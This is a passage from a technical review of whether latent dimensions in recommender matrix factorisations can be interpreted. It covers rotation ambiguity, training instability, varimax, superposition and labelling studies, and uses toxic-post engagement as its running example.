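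The separate rotations make single numbers in an FFM even harder to interpret, but a search through a post's joined vectors still works. Together, these rotations form one large rotation of the joined list, so any direction that picks out crude jokes in one version of the model has an exact counterpart in every other version.

### Aligning one version of a model with the next

This freedom causes problems for services that retrain their models. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) describe the problem at Netflix, where other systems take the recommender's vectors as input. Zielnicki and Hsiao call the dimensions "arbitrary and uninterpretable" and incompatible from one training run to the next. In one scenario, an application collects vectors for 10 million users a day and trains on three months of them, so retraining the recommender would make about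 900 million stored vectors obsolete.

Their remedy includes orthogonal Procrustes, a calculation that finds the rotation bringing one set of vectors as close as possible to another. They tested it on a neural recommender trained at three dates. To compare versions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between models trained two weeks apart, the same user's two vectors had an average similarity of 0.013, about the same as unrelated vectors. After alignment, it was 0.82. For models trained four weeks apart, alignment raised the average from 0.014 to 0.75.

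Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, explain why a rotation is enough to align two models whose dot products roughly agree. If the dot products differ by at most δ (as a root-mean-square average over all pairs), the best rotation brings matching vectors to within an average squared distance of √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of dimensions. They also trained matrix factorisations on successive six-month windows of film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. The vectors of one version were useless for finding similar films in another until a single rotation aligned them. Genre classifiers trained on the first version also worked on later ones, and worked better after a rotation than after an unrestricted linear transformation.

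Much of the apparent change between versions of a model is a change of coordinates. When a service retrains its model, dimension 3 may stop measuring violence even if violent films still lie in a common direction.

### Rescaling and cosine similarity

Rotations preserve angles, so they do not affect cosine similarity, which many researchers use to judge whether two items are alike. Stretching individual dimensions does affect it, and Steck and colleagues show that one common form of regularisation allows such stretching.

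The usual L2 penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. An alternative penalises their product, λ‖AB‖², which grows with the size of the predictions. Since AB is the same for every choice of M, neither the fit nor this penalty determines the scale of any dimension. Earlier experiments found this form more accurate on held-out data than the separate penalty.

The rotated films in Kalra's example lie at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first number of both films by 3 and dividing the first number of every user by 3 changes no prediction, but the films become (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), with a similarity of 0.8. Dividing the films' first numbers by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 instead gives a similarity of −0.8. The toxic film and the comedy can therefore look almost alike, unrelated or nearly opposite while the model's predictions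 stay the same.

Steck and colleagues proved that in a model with as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. They then simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters and trained models with 50 dimensions. Different scalings, none of them extreme, produced very different similarities between items. The separate penalty gives a single answer, but they leave open whether it is the best one.

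Whether a post's vector is close to those of abusive posts therefore depends on how the engineers trained the model. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing users by their predicted ratings, which rescaling does not change.

### Instability that rotation does not explain

Rotation and rescaling produce different solutions that fit the data equally well. Real training runs also end at solutions that differ by more than rotation or rescaling. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of matrix factorisation ten times each on five data sets. They kept the data and its order the same and changed only the vectors' random starting values.

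They then compared the ten items the first run recommended to each user with those recommended by each of the other nine runs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Rotation cannot affect this comparison, because it leaves every recommendation unchanged.

| Data set | Share of table filled | Bayesian Personalised Ranking | Funk's method | Probabilistic factorisation |
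|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 2.51% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last.fm (music) | 0.81% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.16% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| CiteULike (papers) | 0.14% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.06% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The average index in the table, 0.46, means that two lists of ten share about six items, so Gabbolini and colleagues overstate the change a little when they say that more than half of the recommended items differ. In the worst case, Funk's method on the book data, two runs shared only about one recommendation in ten.

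The vectors themselves were unstable too. For each item, the researchers checked whether the ten items with the most similar vectors stayed the same between runs. With Bayesian Personalised Ranking, the index of overlap between these sets of neighbours ranged from 0.45 on Pinterest to 0.73 on Last.fm. Popular items kept their neighbours much better than obscure ones. This is because training corrects a popular item's vector thousands of times, while the vector of an item with few ratings stays close to its random starting point. Making each vector a weighted mix of its neighbours' vectors reduced the instability, and raised the overlap for Funk's method on MovieLens from 0.60 to 0.95.

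In a study of toxic content, the position of one rarely viewed post is therefore weak evidence of anything. A direction estimated from many well-known posts should be more reliable, though Gabbolini and colleagues did not test directions.

### Ways to favour some axes over others

The argument so far applies to a loss that depends only on dot products and lengths. Designers can add something that does depend on the axes, during training or afterwards.

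The simplest choice is to put the finished vectors into a standard form. Selke and Balke apply singular value decomposition to the product AB and sort the dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for. If no two singular values are equal, this fixes every axis except its sign. In Kalra's example it gives exactly the axes labelled "toxicity" and "comedy", but only because no user rated both films above zero. If user 2 had also given film 1 a rating of 1, the first axis would have turned by about 15 degrees, and both films would have scored on it. The first axis is by definition the one that accounts for the most variation, so it may well blend several tastes. The standard form is also not stable over time. Zielnicki and Hsiao found that the variation differed enough between training runs that they still had to rotate each new version to match a reference.

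Non-negative factorisation forbids negative numbers in either set of vectors, so one dimension can't cancel out another. This rules out the 45-degree turn in Kalra's example, which produces −0.71. Only swaps and rescalings of the two dimensions remain possible in that example, because each film has a user who likes nothing else. Real data may contain no such users, and then some other transformations are still possible. *An Interpretable Model for Collaborative Filtering Using an Extended Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Wilhelm, Mohr and Michiels, 2021) cites earlier work reporting that non-negative models recommend less accurately than unconstrained ones.

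A sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the numbers instead of their squares, which favours vectors with many zeros. In Kalra's example, the absolute values total 8 for the five original vectors and 11.3 for the rotated ones, so this penalty would favour the original axes.

The path of training can depend on the direction of the axes even when the loss does not. If the starting vectors are rotated, every later step of ordinary gradient descent rotates with them. AdaGrad, which Juan and colleagues used for FFMs, and Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, adjust the step size for each number in a vector separately, so a rotation can change the length of a step. For example, if AdaGrad's running total of squared gradients starts at zero, its first step for a gradient of (1, 0) has length η, the learning rate. If the same gradient is rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, −0.71),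 both numbers change by η and the step has length 1.41η.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured how much this matters in products of two matrices, the structure of matrix factorisation. The task was to recover a 40-by-40 table with three underlying factors from incomplete measurements. Adam's relative error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for a variant that uses one step size for all parameters. Singh attributes about 30 per cent of the gap to Adam's dependence on the axes and the rest to its uneven step sizes.

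So training does distinguish the axes to some extent. But Singh measured errors and ranks, and did not test whether a person could name the resulting dimensions. The dimensions also remain interchangeable under Adam, because swapping two of them or flipping the sign of one does the same to the result. With random starting values, chance determines whether a taste for comedy would end up in position 3 or position 17.

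### When Varimax recovers real factors

Psychologists argued about the same question before recommender systems existed. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone tried to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, and he rotated his factors until they seemed meaningful. Critics objected that every rotation fitted the scores equally well. Varimax, a procedure from 1958, automated the search for a good rotation. It became standard in statistical software, though textbooks kept repeating the objection.

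Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared values on each dimension, summed over all dimensions. This favours axes on which each dimension has a few large values and many near zero. For the two films in Kalra's example, the squared values on each original axis are 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.25, so the total is 0.5. After the 45-degree turn, all the squared values are 0.5 and the total is 0. Applying varimax to the rotated films would reverse the turn.

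Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that varimax, applied after principal component analysis, can recover the factors that generated the data, apart from their order and signs. They assume that the factors are independent and that each is leptokurtic, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

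The proof relies on Maxwell's theorem. If several quantities are independent, the cloud of points they form looks the same from every angle only when all of them are normally distributed. When each dimension has the same spread, a normal cloud is round, so its shape doesn't show where its axes were. Other shapes have corners or arms that reveal the axes. The critics' objection is therefore correct for normally distributed factors but mistaken for many others.

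The technical condition is that the factor's kurtosis exceeds 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that varies and equals zero in more than five-sixths of cases meets this condition. Suppose 90 per cent of users have no particular feeling about crude jokes, 5 per cent like them (+1) and 5 per cent dislike them (−1). The variance and the average fourth power are both 0.1, so the kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 = 10.

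One analysis recorded which of about 100,000 words occurred in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the main components showed long streaks of points at odd angles to the axes. After Varimax rotation, the streaks ran along the axes, the pattern Thurstone had told researchers to look for before trying to interpret anything.

A taste for toxic posts could plausibly meet the kurtosis condition, if most users have little of it and a few have a lot. The independence condition is a bigger obstacle. If people who enjoy abusive posts also tend to enjoy crude humour, the two tastes are correlated and the theorem does not cover them. The number of factors also matters, and recommenders often have hundreds. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines when the method works or fails as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis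 approaches that of a normal distribution. Kalra's simulation is a case where the method cannot work, because it factorises a randomly generated engagement table and the resulting user vectors follow a normal distribution.

### Readable parameters are not unique ones

Wilhelm and colleagues instead translate ordinary factors into the readable quantities of an extended version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in documents. The extended model describes each user as a mixture of cohorts, where a cohort is a list of probabilities of choosing each item. It also gives each item a popularity value and each user a "conformity" value for how strongly they follow popularity.

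Any matrix factorisation with item biases can provably be converted into this form without changing how it ranks items for any user. The conversion first splits each dimension in two, one for users with positive values and one for users with negative values. It then adds a constant to the items' numbers on each new dimension to make them all non-negative. This raises all of a given user's scores by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. Finally, it rescales the numbers so that they form probabilities.

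Some of the results matched their names. The popularity values had a rank correlation with actual popularity of 0.52 on MovieLens, and of 0.27 and 0.38 on two data sets about books and Amazon products. Users with similar cohort mixtures had more items in common than random pairs did. The evidence for the cohorts was weaker. Films that users had watched were more probable in the users' main cohort than in one they did not belong to, but the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations on held-out films and about 0.05 on the other two data sets. Conformity behaved as expected on the film data but showed no relationship on the book data.

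The converted vectors also depend on the original model's arbitrary choice of axes. In Kalra's example, with biases left out, user 1 belongs entirely to a cohort that chooses the toxic film two times in three under the original vectors. Under the rotated vectors, the same user belongs two-thirds to a cohort that chooses either film equally often and one-third to a cohort that chooses only the toxic film. Both descriptions give the toxic film a probability of two-thirds, so no record of what this user watched could show whether they lean mildly towards it or are mostly indifferent but sometimes interested only in that film.

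Fixing an axis and giving it a meaning are therefore separate tasks. Sorting by singular value fixes the axes but does not show what they measure. Varimax can find axes that correspond to real causes of behaviour if its assumptions hold, but it does not label them. To call any axis or direction "toxicity", a researcher needs information that the engagement table lacks, such as independent judgements of how toxic each post is.

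## Theory: which attributes an engagement objective stores

A matrix factorisation with 50 dimensions can represent at most 50 independent patterns of engagement, but a large platform's records contain many more. Bias terms can account for average engagement, so whether toxicity contributes to any of the 50 depends mainly on how much users differ in their response to toxic posts.

### The patterns a short vector keeps

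Singular value decomposition splits a complete table Y into a sum of patterns:

Y = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines a list of user weights p with a list of item weights q, both scaled to length 1, and the singular value σ measures its size. According to the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the best approximation that k-dimensional vectors can produce is the sum of the k largest patterns. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) applies this theorem to tables of users and items. The squared error of the approximation is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. If a table has singular values of 10, 6, 2 and 1, the squares add up to 141, and two dimensions account for 136 of that, or 96 per cent.

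An L2 penalty removes small patterns even when the model has spare dimensions. *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* (Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2014) proves that on a complete table the penalised model keeps the same patterns but subtracts λ from every singular value, and drops any pattern whose value would fall to zero or below. In the example, λ = 3 leaves values of 7 and 3 and removes the two smallest patterns.

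These results require a complete table in which every cell counts equally. Ratings tables are mostly empty, and the implicit-feedback method of Hu and colleagues weights cells unequally. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (Gillis and Glineur, 2010) proves that, for both kinds of table, finding a near-optimal fit is NP-hard even with one dimension, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. One of the paper's examples, a weighted three-by-three table, has four separate solutions that no small change improves, so training could stop at any of them.

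In another of their examples, no best solution exists. One user rates the first film 1 and has not seen the second, while another rates the first film 0 and the second 1. If the users' numbers are 1 and 0.01 and the films' numbers are 1 and 100, the model matches the three known ratings to within 0.01 and predicts 100 for the missing one. Shrinking 0.01 and increasing 100 by the same factor always improves the fit but makes the missing prediction less plausible.

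The L2 penalty prevents this. One penalised method that Hastie and colleagues describe fills the blanks with the model's current predictions, fits the model to the completed table and repeats. It ends with the largest patterns in a table filled mostly with the model's own predictions. The Eckart–Young theorem is therefore a good but imperfect guide to what a recommender keeps. For example, if few users see a certain kind of post, the known cells may contain too little information about it for the model to find the pattern.

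Gradient training also favours large patterns. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of a factorisation of film ratings during training. The largest grew first and fastest, and many of the others were still far from converging when training ended.

### When users must differ

Suppose tᵢ is 1 for a toxic post and 0 for any other, and aᵤ is the amount by which user u's engagement rate is higher for toxic posts than for others. Toxicity then contributes aᵤtᵢ to the table. If ā and t̄ are the averages over all users and all posts, this contribution splits into three parts:

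aᵤtᵢ = ātᵢ + (aᵤ − ā)t̄ + (aᵤ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄)

The first part depends only on the post, so the item bias can absorb it. The second depends only on the user, so the user bias can absorb it. Only the third requires a latent feature. For n users and m posts, it is a single pattern whose singular value is

σ = √(nm) × (standard deviation of a) × (standard deviation of t)

This is zero if all users respond to toxicity in the same way, however strong that shared response is. If their responses differ, the model stores toxicity only if σ exceeds λ and is among the k largest such values. The formula assumes a complete, evenly weighted table and an attribute unrelated to the other patterns.

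The table below gives the share of posts that users engage with in two invented cases. Half the posts are toxic.

| | Toxic posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Case (a): all users | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Case (b): first half of users | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Case (b): second half of users | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In case (a), the overall average is 0.5, and item biases of +0.1 for toxic posts and −0.1 for the rest fit the table exactly, so every vector can be zero. A feed that sorts by predicted engagement will still put every toxic post above every non-toxic post, for every user. A system can therefore promote toxic posts without any latent feature for toxicity.

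The sorting also turns a moderate gap in engagement into a complete separation at the top of the list. Something similar happens with popularity in real data. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20 per cent of items received 86.3 per cent of interactions, but Lin and colleagues found that these items made up more than 99.7 per cent of a factorisation model's recommendations.

In case (b), toxic posts still average 0.6, so the item biases stay the same. Biases alone give every user the same gap between toxic and other posts, but the real gap is +0.5 for half the users and −0.1 for the rest. One latent feature captures this difference if the first half of users get +1, the second half −1, toxic posts 0.3 and other posts 0. The predictions for toxic posts are then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and those for other posts stay at 0.4.

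Zero has no special meaning on this feature, because only the difference of 0.3 between toxic and other posts matters. Setting toxic posts to 0.15 and other posts to −0.15, with user biases of +0.15 and −0.15, produces the same predictions.

Training produces this feature without anyone intending it, because it reduces the prediction error. In this example, a model with biases alone would show toxic posts first to everyone, since their average is higher. A model that also learns the taste for toxicity shows other posts first to the second half of users, so only half as many people see toxic posts first.

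An attribute is easier to lose when few posts have it. With 1,000 users and 1,000 posts, half of them toxic, case (b) gives σ = 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 150. If only 2 per cent of the posts are toxic, the standard deviation of t falls from 0.5 to 0.14 and σ falls to 42. A penalty of λ = 50 would reduce the σ of 150 to 100 and the σ of 42 to zero, although users disagree about toxic posts just as strongly in both cases. σ is also smaller when few users share a taste. If 5 per cent of users engage with toxic posts at 0.9 and everyone else at 0.3, σ is about 65 when half the posts are toxic and 18 when 2 per cent are.

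### Models without bias terms

Some models, including the basic form of the implicit-feedback method, score items by a dot product alone. Such a model has to use its vectors even in case (a). For example, one coordinate could be 1 for every user, 0.6 for toxic posts and 0.4 for other posts.

Lin and colleagues examined three models of this type on three data sets and compared the item weights in the largest pattern in the predicted scores with the items' popularity. The cosine similarity was above 0.98 in nearly every case, so these weights almost entirely reflected how much engagement each item gets. Lin and colleagues' proof that the weights and popularity must align assumes that popularity follows a power law. Lyubinin extends the proof to any distribution and shows that the alignment can be weaker for some, though the top few patterns together always capture at least as much of popularity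 as the largest one does.

A classifier could therefore predict a post's toxicity from such a model's item vectors even if all users like toxic posts equally. To show that the model has learned differences in taste, a researcher would first have to control for average engagement.

### Attributes that the same people like

Case (c) adds a third kind of post, insult comedy, to case (b). The first half of users engage with it at a rate of 0.8 and the second half at 0.2. The average is 0.5, and the existing latent feature accounts for each half's difference from that average if insult comedy has the same value on it as toxic posts, 0.3. Toxic posts and insult comedy then have identical vectors and differ only in their biases.

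The names "toxicity", "insult comedy" and "rudeness" would all fit this feature. If the first half of users are mostly young, "posts for young people" would fit too. A researcher cannot use engagement data to choose between these names, because no one in the data likes one kind of post without liking the other. Neither extra dimensions nor more data from similar users would help.

Real tastes rarely coincide so completely. Suppose 45 per cent of users like both kinds of post, 45 per cent like neither, 5 per cent like only toxic posts and 5 per cent like only insult comedy. The correlation between the two tastes is then 0.8. If the two kinds of post are equally common, the table contains one pattern for liking both and another for preferring one to the other. Leaving user biases aside, the first pattern's singular value is three times the second's (√1.8 to √0.2). A model with a strong penalty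 or few dimensions may keep only the first pattern.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of merging in small neural networks trained on synthetic data. When two attributes a and b were correlated and the network had room for only one, it stored (a + b)/√2 but not (a − b)/√2.

If the model drops the second pattern, it cannot represent a person who likes insult comedy but dislikes toxic posts, or the reverse. It therefore predicts average engagement with both kinds of post for someone who likes only insult comedy. A new user whose first clicks are all on insult comedy gets high predictions for toxic posts as well.

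In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) base their search for attributes such as "funny" and "violent" on a hypothesis close to the condition derived above. They expect a model to have learned an attribute if the attribute helps to explain preferences "across a broad swath of the user population". If their method finds no trace of an attribute, they infer that it is of limited use for expressing preferences. Consistent with this, they found almost no trace of whether a film came out in an odd or even year.

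The three cases support the first half of the hypothesis, as long as the differences between users are large enough. They also show that finding an attribute does not prove that users care about it. In case (c), a search for toxicity would succeed even if users cared only about the jokes. Failing to find an attribute is also weak evidence that users don't care about it, since a real but rare taste may have been too small a pattern for the model to keep.

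Göpfert and colleagues point out another possible reason for failure. If an attribute lies along a straight direction and the score is a dot product, each user must prefer either as much of it as possible or as little as possible. Nobody can prefer moderately violent films. But a bias term can remove this restriction in some cases. Suppose a user's engagement falls with the square of the distance between a film's violence t and the user's ideal level c:

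−(t − c)² = −t² + 2ct − c²

The item bias can store −t², the user bias can store −c², and one latent feature can store 2ct. The feature is again needed only if users differ in their ideal level, because otherwise the item biases fit everything.

### Superposition

Rotation makes single dimensions unreadable, but a suitable rotation could still give each attribute its own axis if the attributes' directions are at right angles to one another. When a model stores more attributes than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so no rotation can do this. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of storage "superposition".

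*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. The attributes' directions must overlap, meaning that they are not all at right angles, and a single decoding procedure must be able to recover every attribute with little error. Two attributes at right angles still fail the first condition after a 45-degree rotation, even though each dimension then mixes both attributes. This definition is slightly broader than the usual one because it also covers overlapping attributes that do not outnumber the dimensions.

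In Shi and colleagues' simplest example, one number stores two attributes, the first as +1 and the second as −1, so they cancel out when both are present. Suppose each attribute is present in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first attribute and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens in 1 per cent of cases. A linear decoder, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another, explains half of the variance of each attribute, however rare the attributes are. A linear probe can therefore miss an attribute that another method would recover almost perfectly.

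With more dimensions, the overlaps can be slight. For 300 attributes in 100 dimensions, a classical bound requires at least one pair to have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.08, and some arrangements keep the largest overlap close to that. How well a decoder can separate the attributes depends on how many are present at once. If that number doubles, a linear decoder that must work for every combination needs roughly four times as many dimensions, while a method that searches for the few attributes present needs only about twice as many, if the directions are suitable.

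Whether recommenders benefit from superposition depends on their design. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of attributes into fewer numbers and reconstruct it. A linear network kept the most important attributes and dropped the rest, as the Eckart–Young theorem suggests. A network that replaced negative outputs with zero stored more attributes than it had dimensions when each attribute was usually absent. In one case it arranged five attributes as a pentagon in two dimensions.

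A matrix factorisation fitted by squared error is like the linear network, so it gains nothing by storing more attributes than it has dimensions. Its attributes can still overlap, because the patterns it keeps need not match concepts that people have names for. If a researcher looks for 200 tags in a 50-dimensional model, the 200 directions cannot all be at right angles. Models that pass the score through a logistic function and two-tower models with neural networks have nonlinear steps, so the result for linear networks doesn't rule out superposition in them. But Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how much of their findings carries over to real networks.

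### User vectors as mixtures of behaviour

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) also arrive at overlapping directions, but they start from how people behave. Their Amazon paper, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, assumes K behavioural modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", each with its own probabilities for different interactions. A user has a few of these modes, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each interaction is an independent draw from the resulting mixture.

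Now suppose the service turns every interaction into a vector and uses the average as the user's vector. An interaction comes from mode k with probability wₖ, and the average vector of that mode's interactions is dₖ. The user's expected vector is therefore

u = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

For example, if dog lovers average (0.8, 0) and new parents average (0.2, 0.6), someone who is 70 per cent dog lover and 30 per cent new parent has an expected vector of (0.62, 0.18).

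The modes' average vectors overlap for two reasons. Some modes share items, as "coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" do, so their vectors point in similar directions however many dimensions there are. And if modes outnumber dimensions, even unrelated modes have to share directions. Kozaczuk and colleagues call both situations superposition.

Even with the formula, it may not be possible to work backwards from a vector to the modes. If gardeners average (0.5, 0.3), someone who is 40 per cent dog lover and 60 per cent gardener also has an expected vector of (0.62, 0.18). Both explanations use two modes, so preferring the one with fewer modes does not help to choose between them. Experiments are needed to find out whether sparse autoencoders can recover modes in practice.

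Under its assumptions, the argument is exact for the expected value of an average, or of an average multiplied by a fixed matrix. An individual's vector deviates from this expected value by chance, more so for people with short histories. The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful on a live feed, where earlier clicks influence which posts appear next.

Matrix factorisation fits this form in one simple case. If all cells have equal weight, the formula for a user's vector in alternating least squares becomes

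pᵤ = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀz

The matrix (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ is the same for every user, and Qᵀz is the sum of the vectors of the items the user engaged with. A sum differs from an average only in length, so if repeat visits to the same item are rare, the user's vector is again a weighted sum of modes, up to overall scale. With the confidence weights of Hu and colleagues, the matrix differs between users, so the result is only approximate.

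Kozaczuk and colleagues offer a plausibility argument for transformers. They assume that the network's internal vectors are sums of feature directions, and that a user's expected features combine in proportion to the weights of the modes. The second assumption can fail because a transformer represents each interaction differently depending on the others. For example, buying a lead may have a different effect after buying dog food than after buying climbing shoes.

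The argument also requires the user vector to be an average, or another linear combination, of the network's outputs over the whole history. Many systems use only the output at the last interaction. Kozaczuk and colleagues conjecture that training will still produce modes in those systems, but leave the question to future work.

Even where the argument is exact, it does not determine what counts as a mode. A modeller can merge two modes or split one into several without changing the mixture's predictions. In case (c), the users' vectors would be the same whether a taste for toxic posts and a taste for insult comedy were two modes that always occur together or a single mode that covers both.

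## Studies in which people name the dimensions

Selke and Balke found only anecdotal evidence for the common claim that latent features correspond to qualities people can recognise. One example came from Koren and colleagues, who plotted about 30 selected films from the Netflix data by the two most important dimensions of a factorisation. They wrote that anyone who knew the films could "see clear meaning" in the result. The first dimension ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The second ran from quirky independent films like *Punch-Drunk Love* to formulaic mainstream ones like *Armageddon*.

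These labels describe clusters of films more than they name dimensions. The first dimension mixes humour, horror, seriousness and the age and sex of the audience, so it can't show whether the model has learned a taste for crude comedy in particular. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* also appear next to each other in the plot. Koren and colleagues explain that both are admired classics by famous directors, and that the third dimension separates them. They accept that other dimensions may be "completely uninterpretable".

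Takács, Pilászy and colleagues labelled the Netflix data more methodically. They arranged each film's numbers in a two-dimensional grid and added a penalty to the loss that pushed neighbouring cells towards similar values. To label a cell, they listed the films with the highest and lowest values there and chose a phrase that fitted the first group but not the second. They gave neighbouring cells with similar lists the same label. Their labels included "Classic", "Absurd" and "Political protest", and Selke and Balke quote two odder ones, "Typical for men" and "NOT Monty Python".

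The grid penalty depends on which number is in which cell, so rotating the vectors would generally change the loss. But the penalty also makes neighbouring cells similar, so it is partly responsible for any large area with one label. Takács and colleagues call the labelling subjective. In one of their examples, the first *Matrix* film scored higher than its sequels around "Political protest" and "Absurd" and lower around "Legendary". They suggest that the first film may present a unique view of the world while the sequels build on its success, but this interpretation depends entirely on the labels.

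### Four objections to labelling

The obvious way to turn such anecdotes into a study is to show the vectors to many people, ask them to name the dimensions, and measure how far they agree or how long they take. Selke and Balke considered this and concluded that careful design could not rescue it, for four reasons:

- Models usually have between 10 and 100 dimensions, and nobody can take in a space of that size, even with good graphics.
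- Given enough time, people can find a fitting label for almost any dimension. Selke and Balke call this hindsight bias and suspect that it produced "NOT Monty Python".
- People who choose labels freely choose different ones, so a study needs either many more participants or participants trained in a shared vocabulary.
- The axes are arbitrary, because rotated vectors give the same predictions.

Their remedy is to have people describe the items before anyone has looked at the latent features, preferably in an established vocabulary such as the genres and moods that music experts use. An algorithm, rather than a person, then compares the descriptions with the vectors. Selke and Balke used classifiers to apply this method to film genres.

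More participants or better training could address the variation in labels, and a study could limit hindsight bias by including fake dimensions to see whether people name those too. Rotation is harder to address, because even perfect agreement on a name would not show whether the axis was an arbitrary choice among possible rotations.

### Two guessing games

Kunkel, Loepp and Ziegler (2018), in *Understanding Latent Factors Using a GWAP*, tried to collect names that more than one person would choose. A GWAP, or "game with a purpose", is a game whose players do useful work. The researchers trained a ten-dimensional factorisation on 20 million film ratings and picked 25 films to represent each dimension, favouring popular films with a high value on that dimension and neutral values on the others.

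In each round, two players who could not communicate saw the same three films from one dimension, with posters, plots and cast lists. They typed words until they both entered the same one, or agreed to skip the round and lose points. The best strategy was to type words that a stranger would also use for the three films.

The 84 participants, whose average age was 21, played 173 games and made 5,741 guesses, which produced 545 matches. After cleaning the data and dropping words that had matched only once for a dimension, Kunkel and colleagues had 325 matches on 35 words. They weighted each word by how specific it was to a dimension and found that the descriptions of different dimensions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. They conclude that the words reflect real differences between the dimensions.

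The most frequent matches were broad words, with "action" first for six of the ten dimensions and "comedy" or "love" first for the other four. The low similarity is partly due to the weighting, which gives less weight to words that match across the dimensions. Some specific words came from the display, such as "dog", which matched for one dimension because of certain film posters. Players rated their understanding of why the films appeared together at an average of 2.74 on a five-point scale, slightly below the middle. Kunkel and colleagues report no control rounds with randomly chosen films, and two students might type "action" for any three popular films.

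*LittleMissFits* (Kunkel, Loepp and colleagues, 2019) describes a second game, in which players don't name the dimensions. The player sees five films, four from one dimension and one from another, and picks the one that does not belong. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so this design has the baseline that the naming game lacked. It also leaves less room for hindsight bias, because players earn nothing by inventing a clever label for the wrong group of films.

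Over 570 rounds, 46 players identified the odd film out 37.4 per cent of the time with a ten-dimensional model and 28.5 per cent with a twenty-dimensional one. Doubling the number of dimensions made the groups harder to recognise and barely improved the rating predictions, whose error fell from 0.8605 to 0.8599 stars. Commercial models often have far more than twenty dimensions.

Success rates varied widely between dimensions. In the ten-dimensional model, players identified the outsider in 66 per cent of rounds when the four matching films came from a group that included *Blade*, *Starship Troopers* and *The Mummy*. They did so in only 12 per cent for a group that included *Back to the Future*, *Ghostbusters* and *Batman*, even though those three titles look easy to label (perhaps as "eighties blockbusters"). With about 32 rounds per dimension, 12 per cent is consistent with guessing.

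The true margin over chance may be smaller than it looks, because players could spend points on up to two hints. Each hint ruled out one film, so a random guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right after one hint and 33 per cent after two. Kunkel and colleagues do not separate rounds with and without hints. Still, a rate of 66 per cent is hard to explain by luck or hints, so people can recognise at least some dimensions by their top films.

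That result could occur even if the axes were arbitrary. The films that represent a dimension have high values on it and neutral values on the rest, so they lie close together and tend to appeal to the same people. If the axes were rotated, the same selection rule would pick other groups of neighbouring films, which people might recognise just as easily. Neither game included a rotated version of the model for comparison.

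### An axis from boho to preppy at Stitch Fix

Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes chosen by stylists with the help of algorithms, interprets its latent features to learn about style. According to Boyle's *Understanding Latent Style*, the company first trains a matrix factorisation with bias terms on customers' responses to clothes. It then stacks the user and item vectors and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates them so that the first axis accounts for the most variation, the second for the next most, and so on.

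Staff interpret an axis by looking at the items at its two ends. One axis had paisley, fringes, tassels, bell sleeves and maxi lengths at one end, and stripes, polka dots, button-up shirts and fitted cuts at the other. Boyle calls these ends "boho" and "preppy". The company can check this interpretation by testing whether a recorded attribute, such as a paisley print, is statistically associated with an item's position on the axis. Customers' brand preferences were also consistent with the labels, since J. Crew and Banana Republic were more popular at the preppy end.

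This check is stronger than the Netflix anecdotes because someone recorded which clothes are paisley independently of the factorisation. However, it only partly removes hindsight bias if the analyst chooses the attributes after looking at the axis. Boyle gives no figures for how strongly the axis and the attribute are linked, so the case shows how a company uses a name more than how accurate the name is.

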